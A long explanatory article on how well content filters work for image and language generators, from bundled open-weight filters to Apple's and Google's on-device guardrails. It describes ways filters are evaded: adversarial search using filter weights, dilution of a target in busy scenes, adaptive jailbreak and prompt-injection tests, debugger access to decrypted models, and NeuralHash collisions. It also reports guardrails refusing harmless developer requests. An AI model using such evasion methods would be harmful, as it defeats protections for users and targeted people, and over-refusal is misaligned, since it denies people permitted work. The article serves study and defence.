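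For the third part, the researchers set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted these by content, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand. The model classed 73% of the submissions as sexual. Of those, 83% were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, which is roughly 650 requests, or about six in ten of all submissions. Women made up 95% of the people targeted in these requests. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

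Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content. That is reasonable if the comparison is with Spaces that do advertise it, but the true share for ordinary image-editing Spaces could be lower. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they counted requests rather than people, and a few visitors could have sent many of them. A visitor who gets an error may also reword the request and resubmit it, which adds to the count. And people whose requests the big commercial services refuse have more reason to try an unknown Space than people who want to remove a background. Even if the true share were half as large, a developer who opens an image editor to the public should still expect such requests within days.

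The audit provides little evidence about people who run models at home. A Space runs on a server, so its visitors could not have tampered with a filter there, and developers still left one out of nearly every Space. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that Bouchaud told Wired developers could choose whether to add safeguards and many had not. So the 3% measures how often developers add an optional safeguard. Nobody can observe in the same way how often private users remove one.

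Private machines may also account for less of this abuse than their lack of oversight suggests. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that people who make such images typically use cloud services, which require no technical skill or expensive graphics card. A week after publishing the report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can produce intimate images of people without their consent. The prototype relies on the Spaces being public, so it could not test a model on someone's laptop.

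### One removal can serve everyone

Most users will never try to remove a filter, and they don't need to, because one person can remove it or publish a version that never had one, and everyone else can download the result.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, is the classic statement of this argument, applied to pirated music and films. It uses "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied files, from cassettes passed between friends to file-sharing networks, though the word now usually means hidden websites. The argument rests on three assumptions: some users will always be able to get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, users will copy it if that is possible and interesting to them, and fast connections link users to one another. Copy protection therefore has to hold against its most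 capable opponent, because everyone else can get a copy from that person.

A little arithmetic shows how fast this happens. If N people download a model, and each has an independent chance p of removing the filter and sharing the result, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that only one downloader in 100,000 is willing and able to leave out the filter. FLUX.2 [dev] had 320,657 downloads in a single month, which would give about a 96% chance of at least one such person. The one in 100,000 is invented, and downloads are not the same as people, but a more careful estimate would hardly make the filter look more effective.

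The researchers called a protection system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one copy works on all the others. Their example was DVD encryption. After someone broke it, the decryption code spread over websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

Bundled filters are in a worse position than DVDs were. The film on a DVD was encrypted, so someone had to break the encryption before anyone could copy the film freely. Developers of open-weight generators publish the weights in usable form, so there is nothing to break. Biddle and colleagues also considered something closer to a bundled filter, a detector on people's computers that would look for hidden marks in copied films and refuse to play them. They thought a software version would be "largely meaningless",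 even as part of the operating system, because the owner could replace it with other software.

They also objected on commercial grounds that a detector makes a product less useful to its buyer than a rival product without one, because it only restricts what the product can do. Software that unlocks encrypted films, by contrast, lets its owner play films that would not play otherwise. A bundled filter has the same disadvantage as a detector, at least for an owner who doesn't want it.

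The same paper describes one limit to this argument, which is that sharing needs places where people can find the files, and lawyers can find those places too. Legal action closed the early music servers and then Napster, which let users copy songs from one another but kept a central index. Generators today also spread largely through a few big websites, which can take files down. Removal slows the spread without necessarily ending it. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Those models were built to imitate real people, not to avoid a filter, but a model without a filter can move from site to site in the same way.

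The argument also applies only to people who look for an unfiltered generator. Someone who makes pictures for a school newsletter has no interest in one and will probably use whatever the app provides. How many people look depends partly on how often the filter interferes with ordinary work.

### Good reasons to leave a filter out

Many owners have legitimate reasons to remove a filter, such as false positives. The Cosmos face blur is worse for some users because it alters harmless content by design. NVIDIA chose the blur for robotics and self-driving cars, where a pedestrian's face hardly matters. A film student using the same model to plan a scene between two actors would get both faces pixelated.

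Filters also take up memory. Aegis is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which need about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, nearly as much as the whole compressed version of Qwen-Image. A home computer may not have enough memory to run both the prompt filter and the generator. Compression would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Artists also object to filters, because nudes are a standard subject in painting, horror films need blood, and medical illustrators may need both. Black Forest Labs accepts part of this point, since it lets developers adjust some filters, including the one for gore, to suit "legitimate use cases". Bouchaud and Semenzin object to intimate pictures of real people made without their consent, but write that people can also use AI to make erotic content in legitimate and consensual ways. A filter that detects only nudity can't tell the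 two apart, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

Researchers often cannot work with the filter on. To measure how often a generator produces violent or sexual pictures, they have to see the pictures, which the filter replaces with a black rectangle. Filter developers also need to see unfiltered output. NVIDIA's testers collected more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos, and trained annotators rated the videos for several kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5 and marked where the unsafe part began and ended. The testers also tested each component of the guardrail separately to find its weak points. One test looked for unsafe videos generated from harmless prompts, which a prompt filter would not be expected to block.

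Some developers remove a bundled filter because they have a better one, such as one that also covers violence. A separate filter is easy to replace, and one developer's filter can work with another's generator. NVIDIA's page for FLUX.2 [klein] refers users to the Cosmos Guardrail, which NVIDIA built for its own video models.

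## Content the filter fails to recognise

Developers can replace a bundled filter with one of several free alternatives, but all of them make mistakes on ordinary pictures, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Most of these alternatives follow one of three designs.

A similarity filter, such as Stable Diffusion's, compares the embedding of the whole picture with stored concepts. A whole-image classifier learns from labelled pictures to tell "bicycle" from "no bicycle". A body-region detector searches for parts. A bicycle version would draw a box around anything resembling a wheel, saddle or handlebar, give each box a confidence score, and block the picture if any score exceeded the threshold.

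Some newer filters use a vision-language model, which gives written answers to written questions about an image. These models can cover more kinds of content, but they are much larger and slower.

### How often filters are wrong

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight filters on 10,146 pictures, some of them photographs from the web and some AI-generated. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand. The team scored each filter with F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked pictures that deserved it) and recall (the share of unwanted pictures that the filter caught):

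F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On sexual images, the one kind of content it covers, Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter scored 0.785, where 1 is perfect. It did better than two of its obvious replacements, a classifier from LAION (0.738) and NudeNet (0.624).

The filter's F1 score fell from 0.833 on photographs to 0.727 on generated pictures, the kind it was meant for, and the other two also dropped. A classifier trained on generated pictures improved from 0.692 to 0.815, so training data seems to matter at least as much as design.

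When Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into paintings, three classifiers trained on photographs recognised fewer of them as the painting style got stronger. But filters also block real art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on art and counted every block as a false positive. The classifiers blocked between 7% and 36% of the pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection, and between 21% and 48% of a set of contemporary works that had already been censored elsewhere.

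With more recent classifiers, users still have to choose between missing unsafe pictures and blocking safe ones. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compares several on the 1,054 pictures in UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of them unsafe. Falconsai, a whole-image classifier, was right 91% of the time when it flagged a picture, but it missed over 59% of the unsafe ones. The first stage of the team's own system caught 89% of the unsafe pictures but wrongly flagged 36% of the safe ones (133 of 371). The system is a commercial product, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. ShieldGemma 2, an open vision-language filter from Google, classified about 64.8% of the pictures correctly, the same score as a filter that blocks everything.

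The 36% false positive rate, high enough to make a filter unusable, comes from unusually difficult pictures. Qu and colleagues collected them by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones tend to resemble unsafe ones. On a set of photographs without people, every filter in the *KidsNanny* comparison was right about 99% of the time. False positives will be rare for someone who mostly generates landscapes, but someone who draws swimmers or dancers may get them daily.

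Body-region detectors have the same problem. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested one on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to see. It missed 21% and 25% of the visible elements in two sets of existing images, and 12% in a set of generated ones. A detector can miss one element and still flag the picture if it catches another. If it missed each of two elements independently a quarter of the time, it would miss both in about 6% of pictures. In practice the misses are probably correlated, since poor light or an odd angle affects the whole scene.

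The threshold changes these numbers a great deal. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets NudeNet's threshold above the default because the filter produces so many false positives at lower settings. (The name NudeNet covers both a whole-image classifier, which Qu and colleagues tested, and a body-region detector, so figures for "NudeNet" from different papers may describe different programs.)

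People also disagree about what is unsafe. Agreement among Qu's three annotators was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached 0.79 on a similar scale. A filter cannot match all annotators when they differ this much. Some of the differences come from policy, since a nude that breaks the rules of a school app may be fine in an art program. A classifier with one built-in dividing line between safe and unsafe can only become stricter or more lenient overall. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes a vision-language filter that takes the policy as input along with the picture, so the same picture can pass under one policy and fail under another.

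### How other detail hides an object

Similarity filters have a weakness that follows from their arithmetic. Suppose the embedding of a picture has two parts: an amount a in the direction of "bicycle", and an amount b in the direction of everything else in the scene, at right angles to the first. Its cosine similarity to "bicycle" is then

similarity = a / √(a² + b²)

For a bicycle in front of a simple wall, a and b might both be 1, which gives a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71. If the same bicycle is in a busy harbour, with boats, cranes and gulls, b might rise to 3, and the similarity falls to 1/√10, or 0.32. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the first picture and passes the second because the extra detail lowers the similarity, even though the bicycle is plainly visible in both.

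Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the bicycle in the harbour, but it also blocks a picture of a wheelchair. The wheelchair's spoked wheels give the picture a bicycle component of 1 and a component of 2 for everything else, so its similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45. No threshold can block the harbour picture and allow the wheelchair, because the wheelchair scores higher.

Checking parts of the picture separately works better. A crop around the bicycle leaves out most of the harbour, and if b drops to 0.5, the similarity is 0.89, far above either threshold. But every crop is another chance to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless crops and checks nine crops per picture, it will wrongly block 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, of harmless pictures, assuming the mistakes are independent. It also has to run the image encoder nine times. And a close crop of a wheelchair's wheel may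 look more like a bicycle than the whole wheelchair did.

The formula is a simplified model, since real CLIP embeddings do not add up this neatly, but Qu and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Generated pictures often come as grids of four or nine smaller images, and classifiers frequently got these wrong. To test whether the layout was responsible, the team took pictures that the classifiers had recognised and turned them into grids of increasing size. Recognition generally fell. The test started from only 17 pictures, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Dilution should affect body-region detectors less because they score each region separately, but a small object still gives them few pixels to work with.

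### Searching for a miss

An adversarial input is one made deliberately to keep the unwanted content while bringing the filter's score below the threshold. A program finds one by trying many variations of an input and keeping those that lower the score without losing the content.

Access to the weights makes this search much easier. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect its output. The same calculation can show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, so the searcher learns at once which changes help. Someone with only black-box access has to submit one variation after another and may learn only whether each was blocked. The owner of a bundled filter can also make unlimited attempts in private.

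Tiny changes to a picture fool conventional filters far more often when they are chosen using the filter's weights than when they are random. Qu and colleagues tested both kinds of change on pictures that filters had classified correctly. With random changes, the five conventional filters still got at least 99.9% of the pictures right. With changes chosen using the weights, within the same size limit, they got 0.3% or less right under the most effective of three standard methods. Two open vision-language models did better, getting between 47% and 71% right.

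Training partly explains this. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned one of the vision-language models on their own labelled pictures, it got between 89% and 93% right under the same method. They also found that filters were generally easier to fool with generated pictures than with photographs, because the filters' initial classifications of generated pictures were less confident, and a score close to the threshold needs only a small change to cross it.

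These figures are for the filters alone, and a whole pipeline is harder to fool. The team edited finished pictures, but in a pipeline with a working output filter, the user gets a picture only after it has passed. The user would have to influence the generator to produce a picture that passes unedited. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates against three kinds of output filter with only black-box access to them.

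Crafted inputs are often fragile, since a search that stops just below the threshold produces a picture that a small change can push back over it. A filter can therefore check several slightly altered copies of a picture and treat a changing verdict as suspicious. The extra checks take more computing time, and an owner who can read the filter's code can include them in the search.

### Filters that read text

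Prompt filters range from word lists to guard models, the language models that screen other models' inputs and outputs. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakDiffBench*, tested twelve configurations on image prompts, 10,000 of them harmless and 5,750 unwanted. Of the unwanted prompts, 2,000 came from an automated method for getting past filters, some of them with the made-up words taken out. These are some of the results:

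| Prompt filter | Unwanted prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% |

The differences in the table are partly due to different choices of threshold. OpenAI's service caught fewer than half of the unwanted prompts, but it was the best at scoring them above harmless ones, doing so in 93% of randomly chosen pairs. A developer could lower its threshold to catch many more and would probably still block fewer harmless prompts than with most of the others. GPT-4o caught the most because it blocked prompts so readily, including more than half of the harmless ones.

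The zero block rate for Llama Guard 3, Meta's open-weight guard model, needs caution. Meta built it to screen chatbot conversations rather than descriptions of pictures, which could explain the result, but the filter may also have been set up wrongly. The 68% accuracy that Jin and colleagues list for it is also odd, because passing every prompt in this collection would give about 63%. They may have run it on a different selection of prompts.

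I2P, a collection of supposedly inappropriate image prompts that researchers often use to test safeguards, also has unreliable labels. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel it, 36.3% of the prompts turned out to be harmless or irrelevant to image safety. A filter that passed those prompts would have looked worse than it was in any study that used the old labels.

Guard models do better on the conversations they were designed for, but their scores depend on where the test prompts come from. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of all the prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones, which did not come from public collections. It may have learned the style of the public collections, or its training data may have included some of the test prompts. Either would make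 published scores a poor guide to accuracy on the prompts users type. The same caution applies to *DiffGuard* (2024), which presents a text filter for image prompts and claims that it improves on the best existing filters by over 14%.

Wording can also affect a filter's verdict when nobody intends to deceive it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes guard models whose verdict on a chatbot's reply changes with its phrasing even when the meaning stays the same, and proposes a training method to make the verdicts more consistent. Anyone who can download a guard model can look for such inconsistencies for as long as they like, as they can with an image filter.

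### Limits in theory

Better training may reduce all these errors, but it may not always be able to eliminate them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some language models have harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle exists.

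A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a certain amount of computing. In the best-known version, a computer repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using a thousand computers saves no time. The person who makes the puzzle knows the two primes whose product is N and can use them to take a shortcut. Nobody has proved that everyone else has to do the squaring the slow way, but cryptographers have good reason to believe it.

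The next step is to hide a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. "A bench beside a wall" and "a wall beside a bench" ask for nearly the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden information. A long prompt has enough such choices to encode a whole puzzle. The model in the proof recovers the hidden bits, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

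The argument assumes that there are many innocent prompts, since a small number would leave too few choices to hide anything in. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who makes sure the filter is safe. The assumption fits bundled filters well, since they have to share a home computer with the generator.

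Two further results show that a filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In the other, the model has a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt messages. In both cases, the filter can fail if it is too slow to break the encryption. The shared-key result assumes only that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, which is a weaker assumption than the time-lock puzzle requires. Both results need a model that cooperates with the attacker.

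For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that a malicious model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even one that uses more computing time than the model. The proof also assumes time-lock puzzles, and it requires harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise.

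That concession is important for image generators, because a person can usually tell whether a picture contains a bicycle, and a puzzle hidden in the prompt does not change what is visible in the picture. The proof is a bigger problem for prompt filters and for text that only an expert could judge. Even there, it shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, not that the filter shipped with a particular model must fail. No developer is known to have trained an image generator that solves cryptographic puzzles.

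Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They point to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that cost users over 60 million dollars in 2016. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, particularly if the filter's designers have only black-box access to the model. The developers of a bundled filter have the generator's weights, so they could build a check that uses its internal calculations, although anyone running the model locally could still leave that check out.

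### When anyone needs to fool a filter

An owner who can remove a filter has no reason to search for inputs it misses. Evasion matters when the user cannot change the software, such as on a school laptop or when the filter is built into the operating system, as Apple's guardrails are.

These failures also matter when a company runs a publicly available filter on its server, because customers can test inputs on their own copy. If the server uses the same version and threshold, they can submit only inputs that have already worked, so the provider never sees the failed attempts. This is realistic, since most of the few public demos with an output filter used the one from Stable Diffusion. A company can make such inputs harder to find by retraining the filter privately or adding a second one that nobody can download.

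Large providers go further and keep the whole system on their servers. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on three image models: OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2. All three combine a prompt filter, a generator trained to avoid certain content, and an output filter. With only black-box access, the researchers had a language model write prompts designed to produce female nudity, which both companies prohibit, and gradually improve its approach based on the results.

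The researchers requested three pictures for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if people confirmed that at least one picture was explicit. With the best approaches found, 13.3% of prompts succeeded on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 at its stricter default setting. The share of DALL·E 3 pictures that were explicit could be as low as 4.4%, if each successful prompt gave only one. On a fourth service, Leonardo.ai, 40.1% of prompts succeeded even while the program was still looking for good approaches.

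Earlier methods reported success rates of about 30% or more on DALL·E 3, but nearly all of that success disappeared when Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated them with stricter checks. Three methods produced no confirmed successes. The earlier studies had often counted successes with the same sort of filters that developers bundle with generators. In one run, Falconsai, the classifier from the *KidsNanny* comparison, classified every result as a success, while a stricter judge that the team had calibrated against human labels classified none as one. The program had learned to produce pictures that Falconsai wrongly flagged. An automated search that is rewarded for a classifier's false positives will find them as readily as its misses.

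NudeNet made the opposite mistake, catching only 8% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3 and 24% of those from GPT-Image-2. These rates are weaker evidence of its performance on ordinary pictures than they seem, because the providers' own filters had already removed the easy cases. The stricter judge, a version of Google's Gemini with written criteria, was wrong about a third to a half of the pictures it flagged in the nudity tests. The final figures therefore rely on human reviewers, though all of them belonged to the research team and agreed only moderately (0.46 to 0.57).

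The providers also blocked nudity more reliably than any other content in many of the tests. For graphic violence, the estimated success rate was 5.4% on DALL·E 3, 19.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 20.9% on Nano Banana 2. For hateful or dehumanising pictures, it was between 21% and 33% on all three. These estimates are rougher because the team corrected the judge's count for its known error rate instead of checking every picture, and because people agreed less about what belonged in each category.

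Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran a smaller FLUX.2 model on their own system with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter, and changed only the output threshold. Two older automated methods succeeded with 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures at a lenient threshold and with none at a very strict one. Such a strict threshold presumably blocks many harmless pictures too. A provider might accept that for a public service, but an artist working at home would not.

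The team's program made up to 4,000 requests to each of the three main services. A provider can notice that many attempts and close the account or change the filter, but it can't do so when the filter runs on the user's own computer. At ten seconds a picture, a home computer could make 4,000 attempts in about eleven hours, and the user could see the filter's exact score for each one.

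## Filters built into phones, computers and browsers

Apple and Google include language models in their operating systems, and the system service that runs the model also runs its safety filters. An app can request text from this service but can't access the weights, the filter's code or its scores. The user therefore has much less access to the model and its filter than someone who downloads Stable Diffusion.

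### What the operating system can lock

Suppose a poetry app on an iPhone asks Apple's built-in model for a poem about a bicycle, and Apple has decided to block bicycles. The app hands the prompt to the operating system, which checks it, runs the model, checks the poem, and returns either the poem or an error. To skip the checks, the app would have to reach the model some other way. The research group of the company behind the RSA security conference looked for direct access to the unencrypted weights and found none, according to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*

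Apple signs its system software with a cryptographic signature that nobody else can produce. The device verifies the signature before running the software, so a copy with the filter removed won't start. The system also prevents apps from accessing the memory of the process that runs the model, and the model files are encrypted.

Encrypting only the filter would achieve little, because people can skip a filter without reading it. Apple's encryption works because Apple also keeps the generator closed, so the only working copy on the phone runs with the filter. Encryption could not protect the filter on an open-weight generator such as FLUX.2, because the device's owner can download the weights again and run them in a program without the filter.

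On Android, a system service called AICore holds Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones. Android isolates AICore from most other software, and only a full system update can change the short list of exceptions, according to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation. AICore also has no direct internet access. A separate open-source app downloads its models (Google, 2024).

Google built this isolation mainly to protect people's data, but it also makes the filter harder to remove. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes the underlying sandbox, which Google made for features that process background sound, camera images or a phone's location. AICore also keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. This protects privacy, but it leaves Google without a log that could reveal someone trying 4,000 variations of a blocked request.

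Apple's protections are easier to switch off on a Mac than on an iPhone. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan et al., 2026) examines the service to which Apple devices send requests that are too hard for the local model. At the time, Apple let only its own software use the service directly. The researchers switched off two system protections that a Mac's owner can disable, then built a chat app that used the service. They recommend doing this only on dedicated research machines, because it severely weakens security and stops some apps from working. To confirm their findings on an iPhone, they used a special research device. They were not trying to remove a safety filter, but the filters on a Mac presumably depend on the same protections.

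Apple locks its own model, but a Mac owner who dislikes its filters can run a different model, which is easier than defeating them. Apple has opened the interface that apps use for its own model to nearly any other language model, including ones that run locally (*What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, 2026).

Google has less control over Gemini Nano in Chrome, where the weights are stored in a folder that users can find and delete. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the guide for websites and browser extensions that use the model, tells developers to acknowledge a policy on prohibited uses and describes no filter. It does suggest using the model itself as a filter, to blur or hide news articles on subjects the reader has chosen.

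### Trained behaviour and guardrails

Apple trains its model to treat sensitive subjects carefully and uses separate guardrail models to check inputs and outputs. Apple (2025) describes the built-in guardrails as a "base level of safety" for apps. The company trained them with data for each supported language and had native speakers look for weaknesses.

According to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the guardrails check the developer's instructions and tool calls (the requests a model makes to other functions of an app) as well as the user's prompt. They also check the model's output, partly to catch harmful answers to prompts crafted to pass the input check.

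If content fails a check, the app receives an error and its developer decides what the user sees. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the user didn't ask for anything, and otherwise explaining the problem or offering an alternative. Image Playground, Apple's picture app, lets people undo the prompt that caused the error, which is more helpful than the black rectangle Stable Diffusion shows in place of a blocked image.

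Apple compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something harmful gets through only if the holes line up. It asks developers to add their own layers, such as careful instructions to the model or a fixed menu of prompts. An app that generates bagel flavours might also need an allergy warning, which no general filter would supply.

Combining a model's safety training with guardrails is reassuring only if they miss different requests. If each misses 10% of harmful requests independently, 1% will get past both. But a request that seems innocent enough to get past one may well get past the other. If half of the harmful requests that get past the guardrails also get past the model's training, 5% will get past both.

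Apple's filters look for many more kinds of content than Stable Diffusion's did. DIGITIMES reports that Apple sorts sensitive content into six groups with 58 subcategories. The software developer Willison quotes instructions from a 2024 test version of Apple's software that appear to belong to a filter for image requests. Under these instructions, a language model had to label each request safe or unsafe and choose from 12 categories, including gore, self-harm and weapons, for each unsafe one.

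Google documents the same arrangement for Gemini Nano on Android, with a safety-trained model and filters on both the prompt and the result. It claims the filters work "without any loss in quality", which is hard to believe without error rates, since filters generally block some harmless content. Google also tells developers to assess the risks of their own apps, because what is acceptable varies by app.

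### Tests of Apple's guardrails

*A First Look*, from the security vendor CyCraft, reports one of the few detailed public tests. In June 2025, the company's researchers tested Apple's model on the first beta of macOS 26 with 2,280 jailbreak prompts, which try to get answers that a model should refuse. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and how convincing and specific it was. The researchers converted these judgments to a score from 0%, for a model that complied completely, to 100%, for one that resisted. Apple's model averaged 99.5%, compared with 98.6% for a DeepSeek model, 95.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and 92.9% for a small Llama model.

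The 99.5% is an average score, not the share of prompts that Apple's system blocked. The guardrails stopped most prompts before the model could answer, and each error they returned counted as a perfect score, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored 100%. CyCraft mentions that a question about making tea got an answer, but reports no larger test with harmless requests. It also seems to have compared Apple's model, with its filters, to other models that had no filter.

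Apple's system did less well against 196 prompts that tried to override a developer's instructions, resisting 70.4% of them, hardly better than GPT-4.1-nano at 69.5%. Apple advises developers to put important instructions in capital letters, and when this was done the system resisted 76.0%. The difference is about 11 prompts, which could easily be chance, though CyCraft calls it a significant gain.

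Testing with a fixed list of prompts also makes a filter look stronger than it is, because real users can change their prompts after a refusal. CyCraft therefore ran an adaptive test, starting with 50 prompts from a standard collection. A second language model read each of Apple's answers and rewrote the prompt until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. Most runs ended in a block or a refusal. The researchers judged that 13 of the 50 produced detailed technical material that someone could misuse, and that five more were ambiguous.

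CyCraft doesn't consider those 13 answers overtly harmful, and with only 50 runs the true rate could be between about 15% and 40%. The model also has only about 3 billion parameters, and Apple warns developers not to rely on it for facts. The result is therefore weak evidence of danger, but it suggests that the guardrails detect blunt requests better than ones that look academic or technical.

In a newer test, RSAC's researchers got past both the guardrails and the model's training with 76 of 100 prompts. They reported the problem to Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Users get the improvement by installing the update, whereas Stability AI cannot update the copies of its filter that people already have.

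RSAC was worried about outsiders who might hijack an app and reach the user's health data or family videos. It estimated that 100,000 to 1 million people or more already used vulnerable apps, but this figure is very rough because it is based on numbers of App Store reviews. The phone's owner wants the filter to stop this kind of attack and has no reason to tamper with it.

### Harmless requests that Apple's system refused

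Many developers complain that Apple's guardrails block too much. In iOS 26, the guardrails often refused text that contained the names of Apple's own products, according to MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts*. In a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee wrote that the company was working on false refusals and asked developers to send examples.

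Apple has since adjusted the guardrails more than once. Its change log, *Foundation Models updates*, lists an improvement in February 2026 that was meant to block harmless content less often, and in June the company promised further improvements in iOS 27. But complaints continued. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports learning from users' complaints that requests which had worked for some time began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5.

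Another developer was building a snooker app on a beta of iOS 27. The app looks up players on the developer's own server and has Apple's model present the results. It failed when someone asked about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player, as the developer describes in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. (Stable Diffusion's filter had trouble with the same surname in 2022, though the causes may be unrelated.)

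Apple offers developers a more permissive guardrail setting, which fixed the error for plain text. But the setting doesn't apply to structured output, which the snooker app needs to fill in a player card with separate fields for name, nationality and date of birth, so the error returned.

The model's training can also cause false positives. In a forum thread titled *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app describes using Apple's model to summarise people's own glucose and menstrual cycle data. This had worked since early 2026, but on the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt. The permissive setting made no difference, because the guardrails passed the requests and the model itself refused them. A second developer, working on a journaling app, replied that they had the same problem.

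These few complaints aren't enough to establish how often Apple's system refuses harmless requests, because some are about test versions and developers whose apps work have little reason to post. Some reports may not concern safety. In *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models*, Azish claims that the system can return the same error when the model's files are missing.

Still, the complaints show a drawback of building the filter into the operating system. Apple's model changes when a person updates the device, and Apple tells developers to test their prompts again each time. Developers who rely on Apple's model can't keep using a version that worked, as they could with a bundled filter, and have to accept any new false positives on every device that installs the update.

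### Why an encrypted model has to be decrypted

Apple also lets developers encrypt models that they put in their own apps, such as a bicycle detector in a cycling app. Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, traced how this works:

1. Apple's development software compiles the model and encrypts it with AES-128, a standard cipher that uses a 128-bit key.
2. The software uploads the key to Apple's server.
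3. The user installs the app. The encrypted model comes with it or arrives later as a separate download.
4. When the app first starts, the device fetches the key from Apple and stores it.
5. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, uses the key to decrypt the model so that the app can run it.

A 128-bit key is too long to guess, so Pastuszak, a security consultant, tried to get it from the device. He failed because Apple has made the code that fetches and handles the key very hard to follow. But he found he could connect a debugger, a tool for inspecting programs, to the running app and give the model his own inputs. The app had already decrypted the model, so he could use it without the key.

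Decryption is unavoidable because a processor can't do ordinary arithmetic with encrypted weights. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 6, the product should be 3. Encryption might turn the 0.5 into 8,213, and multiplying that by 6 gives a meaningless number. Cryptographers have developed ways to calculate with encrypted data, but these methods are far too slow to run a large model on a phone. An ordinary device therefore has to hold the readable weights in memory while the model runs, however well the system hides them.

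This barely inconveniences the user, because the device needs an internet connection only to fetch the key the first time and can use the stored key after that.

Pastuszak studied other developers' models, and Apple may protect its own files differently. In 2025, someone published decrypted copies of safety files from Apple's generative models.

### NeuralHash

Outsiders had extracted one of Apple's hidden image models four years earlier. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. The check relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit string.

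Unlike an ordinary hash, Apple's NeuralHash was designed to give the same string for a picture and for slightly altered copies, such as a smaller version. The phone would compare this string with a protected list of known abuse pictures, but the owner could not read the list or see the result. Apple could examine the matches only after an account had about 30, and a person would then review them.

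Within two weeks, a developer found NeuralHash in Apple software already in use and published a way to rebuild it on an ordinary computer. This gave researchers the network but not the list of known pictures. One of them soon made a meaningless grey image with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Others found pairs of unrelated photographs in a standard collection that happened to share a hash. Academic researchers later showed that small changes to a picture could change its hash, so a known picture could escape detection.

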